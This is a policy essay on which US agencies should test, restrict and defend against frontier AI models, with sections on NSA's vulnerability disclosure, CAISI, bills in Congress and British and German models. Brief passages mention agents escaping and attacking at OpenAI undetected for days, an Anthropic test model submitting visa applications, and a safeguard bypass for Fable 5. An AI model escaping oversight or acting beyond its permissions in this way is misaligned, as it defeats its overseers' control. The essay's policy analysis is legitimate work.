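Giving NSA the proposed first look would be riskier, because NSA could know about a weakness for months while NIST went on approving the algorithm. Companies should report to both agencies at once, with a deadline for NIST to tell civilian users what to replace. NSA could still check the attack and protect classified networks, but it couldn't delay the civilian warning on its own. NIST would need more staff with clearances to handle the reports.

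### Secrecy and prompt warning

Secrecy is more justified here than for an ordinary software flaw because replacing a widely used algorithm takes years, while a software maker can often release a patch within weeks. Publishing the method would give attackers a head start on nearly everyone who uses the algorithm. Even naming the algorithm would show rival researchers where to look.

Operators need to know what to replace first. NSA's six-step list begins with an inventory of an organization's cryptography, according to R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). A small utility that finishes its inventory still won't know whether its elliptic-curve systems are in more danger than its RSA systems. Soghoian warns that panic could lead to rushed upgrades that take important systems offline. In Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption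 warnings spark confusion* (2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but advised businesses to move quickly.

Rumors spread about which algorithms were vulnerable. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who said his company had been briefed, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were both affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the methods NSA had flagged that common 256-bit elliptic curves could be attacked without a quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", a word cryptographers often use even when an attack is still impractical. The Financial Times reported that the research did not break RSA-2048, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*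 (2026).

These accounts are mostly compatible, and foreign intelligence services can read them too. A week after December 2, defenders still had no official list of which algorithms to replace first. Officials could confirm one without revealing the method, and doing so would give away less than it would have on December 2, because attackers already had a plausible list of targets.

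## Which agency should lead

People who argue over which agency should "lead" on AI-related cyber risk often have different jobs in mind. There are at least five:

- testing models to find out what they can do;
- setting thresholds, which means deciding how much hacking ability calls for extra precautions;
- restricting a model by delaying its release or limiting who can use it;
- defending networks;
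- coordinating the agencies that do the other four.

An agency that is good at testing AI models may be a poor choice for setting the threshold for release or enforcing it. A tester needs developers to cooperate, and they may cooperate less with an agency that can also shut down their products. Setting a threshold requires technical knowledge, but it also requires judging whether it is worse to hold back a harmless model or to release a dangerous one, and engineers are no better qualified than others to make that judgment.

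### The candidates compared

The June executive order gave NSA, Treasury and CISA the main roles in assessing models. The table compares them with four other existing candidates and a body that Congress could create. "Openness" means how much an agency tells the public about its methods and decisions.

| Candidate | Expertise | Classified access | Legal authority | Staff | Openness | Conflict of interest |
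|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Excellent at hacking and codebreaking | Full | Can give orders on national security systems; decides which models are "covered" | Large | Low | Uses software flaws to spy |
| CAISI | Strong at testing models | Limited, mostly through partners | None over companies | Small | Fairly high, when officials let it publish | Commerce also promotes American AI |
| CISA | Strong at defending networks | Good | Can give orders to civilian agencies | Lost about a third | High | Few |
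| Treasury | Knows banks; new to AI | Good | Sanctions; some influence over banks | Unclear which offices would do the work | Low | May put finance first |
| Energy's laboratories | Broad science and supercomputing | Excellent | None over developers | Large | Mixed | Energy has computing agreements with AI companies |
| BIS | Export law | Good | Can require export licenses | Mostly licensing and enforcement | Low when it uses private letters | Weighs trade against security |
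| National Cyber Director | Cyber policy | Good | None to give orders | A few dozen | Low | Serves the President directly |
| New statutory body | Would have to hire it | Up to Congress | Up to Congress | None at first | Up to Congress | Companies could gain influence over it |

No existing agency does well in every column. NSA and CAISI, the two strongest candidates for testing, have nearly opposite weaknesses.

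### NSA and the vulnerabilities equities process

The best argument for having NSA lead is its skill. Its staff break into well-defended foreign networks, so they know what a capable attacker would try with a new model. They can also test models against classified networks and known enemy techniques. A tester without that experience might get a poor performance out of a dangerous model and conclude that it was safe.

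The main objection to NSA leading is that it uses software flaws as well as fixing them. If it finds one in a popular phone, it can tell the manufacturer, which protects everyone who installs the patch, or keep quiet and use the flaw to spy. The government chooses between the two through the *vulnerabilities equities process*, where "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies.

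The White House published the rules in a 2017 charter. An agency that finds a flaw nobody has made public submits it for review, and a board from ten departments and agencies decides whether to disclose it. The members include the CIA and the Defense Department, but also Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security. They consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how much damage an attacker could do. They weigh these risks against the flaw's value for intelligence, police or military operations, and also consider the effects on American companies and foreign relations. If they can't agree, they vote. Each year, the board must reconsider every flaw it has kept secret.

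The charter favors disclosure in most cases, but agreements with foreign partners or private companies can limit what the government discloses, and NSA runs the office that manages the process.

A flaw in Microsoft Windows shows the risk of keeping flaws secret. Former officials told The Washington Post that NSA had used an exploit for it, called EternalBlue, for more than five years. The agency warned Microsoft after learning that someone had stolen the tool, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. The thieves published the exploit in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that hadn't installed the patch. But NSA does disclose some valuable flaws. In January 2020, it publicly reported a serious one in how Windows checks digital certificates.

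NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but not how long it had used them first. Because AI can find many more flaws, withholding even a small share matters more. An agency that withholds 9% would keep nine flaws out of 100, but 900 out of 10,000. The review would also become unmanageable, since spending 20 minutes on each of 10,000 flaws would take the board more than a year and a half of full-time meetings.

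NSA could learn of new software flaws by testing AI models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, found several zero-days during Irregular's tests. If NSA ran such a test, it would learn of the flaws first, and a confidentiality agreement with the model's developer might make them harder to disclose. NSA's testing agreements should therefore require it to report each flaw within a fixed period unless the board votes to keep it secret.

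NSA's defenders can fairly reply that the agency already looks for flaws, so this conflict exists whether or not it tests models. They can add that foreign spies will use AI to find flaws whatever NSA does. Both points justify giving NSA access to models, but it can have that access without being the only evaluator. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to evaluate the models.

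### Who should test models

CAISI is the obvious civilian choice. It already has agreements with five leading developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the center is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI.

But CAISI has little money, about $15 million this year, including $5 million from a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The White House has also sidelined it easily. In April, officials removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In June, CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's new model days before the export controls, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision to impose them.

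These problems are easier to fix than NSA's conflict of interest. Congress could multiply CAISI's budget several times for less than many federal computer projects cost, but it can't remove NSA's interest in exploits without splitting the agency. CAISI also has a conflict of interest, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which exists partly to help American companies grow. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State departments for this reason.

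The June order gave the Energy Department no tasks, but its 17 laboratories make it a strong candidate to lead. Horizon notes that their supercomputers were the first to host frontier models in classified settings. Three of the laboratories design or support nuclear weapons and have secure facilities and experts in chemical, biological and nuclear threats. If the next serious danger from AI is biological, the laboratories will be better prepared than an agency focused on hacking. However, if the department led, developers would have to deal with an agency that also wants their help with supercomputing and scientific research.

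CAISI should run the testing program and keep the agreements with developers, while NSA and the laboratories do the tests that need classified networks or knowledge. Developers would then deal with one office, and no single agency could keep an inconvenient result to itself. For this to work, CAISI would need more staff with security clearances, because otherwise it would have to accept NSA's classified results without being able to check them.

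### Who should set the thresholds

NSA has an advantage in setting thresholds because it knows which American defenses a model could beat. But a model's designation affects its developer's business, and NSA can't easily explain a classified decision to the public.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes public criteria covering a model's abilities, how serious a problem must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a company gets, and how it can appeal. NIST could write these criteria after public comment, and NSA could keep the test questions secret.

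A civilian agency could give in to companies that wanted a high threshold. Requiring it to publish NSA's objections, with any classified details removed, would make this harder to hide. It would also show whether NSA was asking for an unusually low threshold because it wanted early access to more models.

### Who should be able to restrict a model

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) one large advantage is that it can act overnight. But export law governs foreigners' access to technology, so it is a poor way to stop a dangerous model within the United States. BIS also isn't set up to judge how dangerous a model is.

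The Atlantic Council proposes dividing the work among three agencies. CAISI would review models, BIS could restrict a model only after CAISI made a written finding, and CISA would supply threat data. Before ordering a company to suspend a widely used model, the government would have to find "broad, ongoing harm" in writing. The commerce and intelligence committees in both chambers of Congress would get the finding within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

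Had this arrangement been in place when Amazon warned officials on June 11 about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, CAISI would have had to test the technique on Fable 5 and on weaker models, and someone would have had to sign the result. If CAISI had found, as Anthropic later reported, that at least eight other models could write the same exploit code, it would have had no basis for a finding, and BIS could not have acted against the model. If the technique had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos 5, BIS could have acted on June 12, and the committees would have had the evidence by June 14.

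The proposal is a clear improvement on a private letter, but CAISI and BIS both answer to the Commerce Secretary, who could press CAISI for the finding that BIS wanted. Burns's removal suggests that CAISI's head would have trouble refusing. Congress could reduce the risk by letting the secretary overrule CAISI only in writing, with a copy to the committees.

CISA also wouldn't have all the relevant threat data. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in June that he worried foreign military intelligence would use the models. Evidence of that would more likely come from the NSA or the CIA, so CAISI would need their help to assess it.

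The standard of "ongoing" harm is too strict, because it could require the government to wait for an attack even when it had good evidence that one was coming. "Likely and serious harm" would be a better standard. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the controls on Anthropic's models, which lasted 18 days, but it would matter more in a longer dispute.

### Whether companies would share less

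The Atlantic Council also sees a risk in its own plan that companies may tell CAISI less if what they disclose can lead to restrictions.

It is reasonable to worry that developers will hide problems if reporting them can lead to restrictions. Suppose a developer discovers a jailbreak before launch, and a month of restrictions would cost it $100 million. If reporting the jailbreak leads to restrictions 20% of the time, a report costs the company $20 million on average. If the company doesn't report it, there may be a 10% chance that an outsider finds the jailbreak and the government imposes the same restrictions. That would cost $10 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would not report the jailbreak.

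A penalty for concealment would have to exceed $100 million to change this calculation. Giving the company time to fix the problem could work better. If a prompt report cut the chance of restrictions to 5%, the average cost of reporting would fall to $5 million, and users would get a safer model.

Companies' behavior since June suggests that the threat of enforcement may increase sharing, at least for a while. Anthropic promised the government earlier access after the export controls, and OpenAI kept experts in Washington to answer officials' questions. But this doesn't settle the question, because officials could see these actions, and nobody outside the companies knows what they decided not to mention.

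Aviation's reporting system offers a partial solution. Pilots in the United States can report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar system for AI could protect a developer that promptly reported a weakness, but not one that hid an attack on another company.

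The Atlantic Council says the thresholds for review shouldn't depend on what companies volunteer. This works for a model's abilities, because CAISI can test any model once it is on sale, but not for events that only the developer can see, such as the agents' first escape at OpenAI in May. The government would learn about those events only through a legal duty to report, a whistleblower or an inspector inside the company.

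### The case against a federal gatekeeper

Some people don't want any agency to have the power to hold back a model. Officials with that power tend to be too cautious, because they will be blamed for approving a model that criminals later use, but probably not for delaying one that could have helped prevent an attack on a hospital. They can also reward friends and punish critics, and the administration's fight with Anthropic makes this more than a theoretical concern. A U.S. agency also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a similar model a few months later.

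Trump has expressed a version of this view. He said in September he would "never stifle" the technology, and told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. His administration's actions have been less consistent, and an essay published by the Foundation for American Innovation described the June order as an involuntary preapproval system.

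Opponents of a gatekeeper can point to the courts as an alternative. The prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to be careful without letting an official choose which products to allow. OpenAI already faces California's lawsuit and, Duball reports, a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face. But lawsuits come after the harm, and victims may struggle to prove which model an attacker used. A large attack on hospitals or the power grid could also cost more than a developer can pay.

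The case against a gatekeeper is convincing for routine licensing but less so for a narrow emergency power, because the government has already shown it will use whatever law is available when alarmed. Without a statute defining that power, officials will keep doing this with no published criteria and no appeal. A law that put the burden of proof on the government and let a court review each order quickly would probably leave developers with more freedom than they have now.

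### Who should defend networks

NSA protects national security systems and CISA protects civilian ones, and there is little reason to change that division. NSA has greater technical skill, but many hospitals and local governments would be reluctant to let a spy agency examine their networks. CISA also has years of experience advising them.

CISA's problem is a lack of capacity. It had lost about a third of its staff, and by June it was on its third acting director, with no recent director confirmed by the Senate. The June order directed the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, to expand cybersecurity hiring through Tech Force, a program that brings technologists into the government for limited periods. Temporary hires are useful for a new project, but a hospital that calls CISA during an attack needs someone who already knows its systems and the other agencies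 involved.

Treasury knows little about industrial control systems or hospital equipment, but Secretary Scott Bessent has the President's attention. Horizon reports that Bessent called Mythos's abilities a "step function change" and pushed for faster action to protect infrastructure beyond the financial system. Treasury should keep leading on banks. If it also leads on other sectors because Bessent is influential, that arrangement may end when he leaves office.

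### The industry accord and the Super Intelligence Force

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross would normally coordinate this work, but his office is small and had lost some of its AI staff shortly before June. Trump added another layer in the fall.

On September 29, Trump and six technology executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls" and have an independent auditor check whether they work. Each company also agreed to set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Duball writes that the controls should monitor models' abilities and alignment and keep them from hacking into other systems.

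These promises resemble the rules for corporate accounting, which also rely on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. But the law requires public companies to follow the accounting rules, and executives who falsely certify their accounts can go to prison. Trump called the AI accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. The companies had already adopted or promised some of its measures. The accord could still be useful if the auditors publish their findings, because customers and insurers could then compare companies. The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

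On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members.

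The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force asked the President's science advisers for a study on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

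Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". However, no federal law sets a deadline for reporting such problems or a penalty for missing one.

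A senior group close to the President has advantages in coordination. It can settle disputes that Cairncross's small office can't, and Clayton's staff can bring in intelligence about foreign AI. Clayton also knows how a system of audits and disclosure works from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The group's leadership is a problem, though, because it includes neither CAISI, which has the testing agreements, nor CISA. Anthropic would also have to report its failures to a Pentagon official while it is fighting the Pentagon in court. It would be better to send the reports to CAISI or CISA, with copies to the Pentagon when the failures affect military systems.

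### The bills in Congress

Executive orders are an unstable basis for any of these jobs. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in the June order resemble tasks in President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked. A statute would be harder to undo, and several bills would assign some of the work.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June, would write CAISI's present duties into law. It would raise the center's funding to $20 million, the most House rules allowed, and commission a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more authority. The bill would make the center harder to abolish and perhaps easier to staff, but it would not let CAISI restrict a model.

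Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted the Great American AI Act, which would authorize $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST while keeping it in Commerce. CAISI would license private organizations to audit frontier developers. Each developer would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's advice. Transformer reports that the draft lost most of its Democratic support because of a provision overriding state laws.

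In July, the two introduced part of the plan as a separate bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Audits could examine what a hacking test misses, such as whether a company acts on its staff's warnings. They would be much less useful if developers could choose a lenient auditor, so it would matter a great deal how well auditors are licensed.

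A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would give NSA more power. It would require developers to give NSA a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST would develop the tests that determine which models are covered, as King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* explains. A civilian agency would therefore write the standard, and NSA would test models against it. Developers wouldn't have to wait for NSA to finish testing before releasing a model, so the bill would create a duty to provide access rather than a licensing requirement.

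A company that didn't comply with the bill would be fined at least $100,000 a day. At the minimum rate, the fines would take 1,000 days to reach $100 million, the amount Anthropic committed in usage credits for Project Glasswing. A large developer might choose to pay unless the government set a much higher fine. The bill would also give NSA the weights of every leading American model, which makes it more important to have rules on what the agency does with the flaws it finds. Senator Warner's office (2026) says the bill would modernize how the government identifies and discloses AI-related vulnerabilities, and create a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents.

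The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act followed OpenAI's July disclosure within days, according to The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter. Quick shutdown is valuable, but it would not have been enough at OpenAI, where monitoring missed the agents' attack for days, so a shutdown rule needs to be paired with a monitoring rule.

Senate negotiators went furthest in a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On September 29, the day of the accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass another of his bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, but Senator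 Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Congress could also choose a lead agency through the annual defense bill. It has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members often attach measures that would fail alone. The bill for fiscal 2021 created the National Cyber Director, and the one for fiscal 2020 required yearly reports to Congress on the equities process. But the armed services committees write the first drafts, and they are more likely to give NSA new duties, possibly including civilian work, than to reorganize the Commerce Department.

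None of these bills creates a fully independent regulator. Such a body could hire both cleared and uncleared experts, publish its criteria and hear appeals. It would be best suited to restricting models because it would neither promote products nor spy on foreign networks. But it would take years to build, and the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect the heads of such bodies from dismissal. For the next few years, a stronger CAISI with a court to review the government's orders is more realistic.

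### Britain and Germany

Britain places model testing outside its intelligence agencies but network defense inside one. AISI, its testing institute, belongs to the science ministry. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises companies and public bodies, is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to NSA. GCHQ has its own process for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw.

AISI has no power to block a model either. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, and appears to have more influence within its own government. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became its interim director last year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their new models in June listed several weaknesses that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. CAISI may also have found some,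 since it keeps most of its results private. Still, AISI's example suggests that a testing agency can matter without legal power over developers if it has money and ministers listen to it.

Germany goes further in separating defense from spying. Its Federal Office for Information Security grew out of the foreign intelligence service's cipher office and became a civilian agency in 1991. Companies can therefore report flaws to the office without reporting them to a foreign intelligence service. The separation isn't complete, because the office answers to the Interior Ministry, which also oversees police who want to get into suspects' phones.

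Germany also leaves most of the power over frontier models to the European Union. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and require its provider to restrict or withdraw it, under powers scheduled to begin in August 2026. The United States could copy the German separation by moving NSA's defensive staff to CISA, but those staff are good at their work partly because they work beside people who break into networks. Britain has a well-funded civilian tester that can call on intelligence experts. That arrangement would be easier to copy and would preserve more of the knowledge defensive staff gain from working beside those people.
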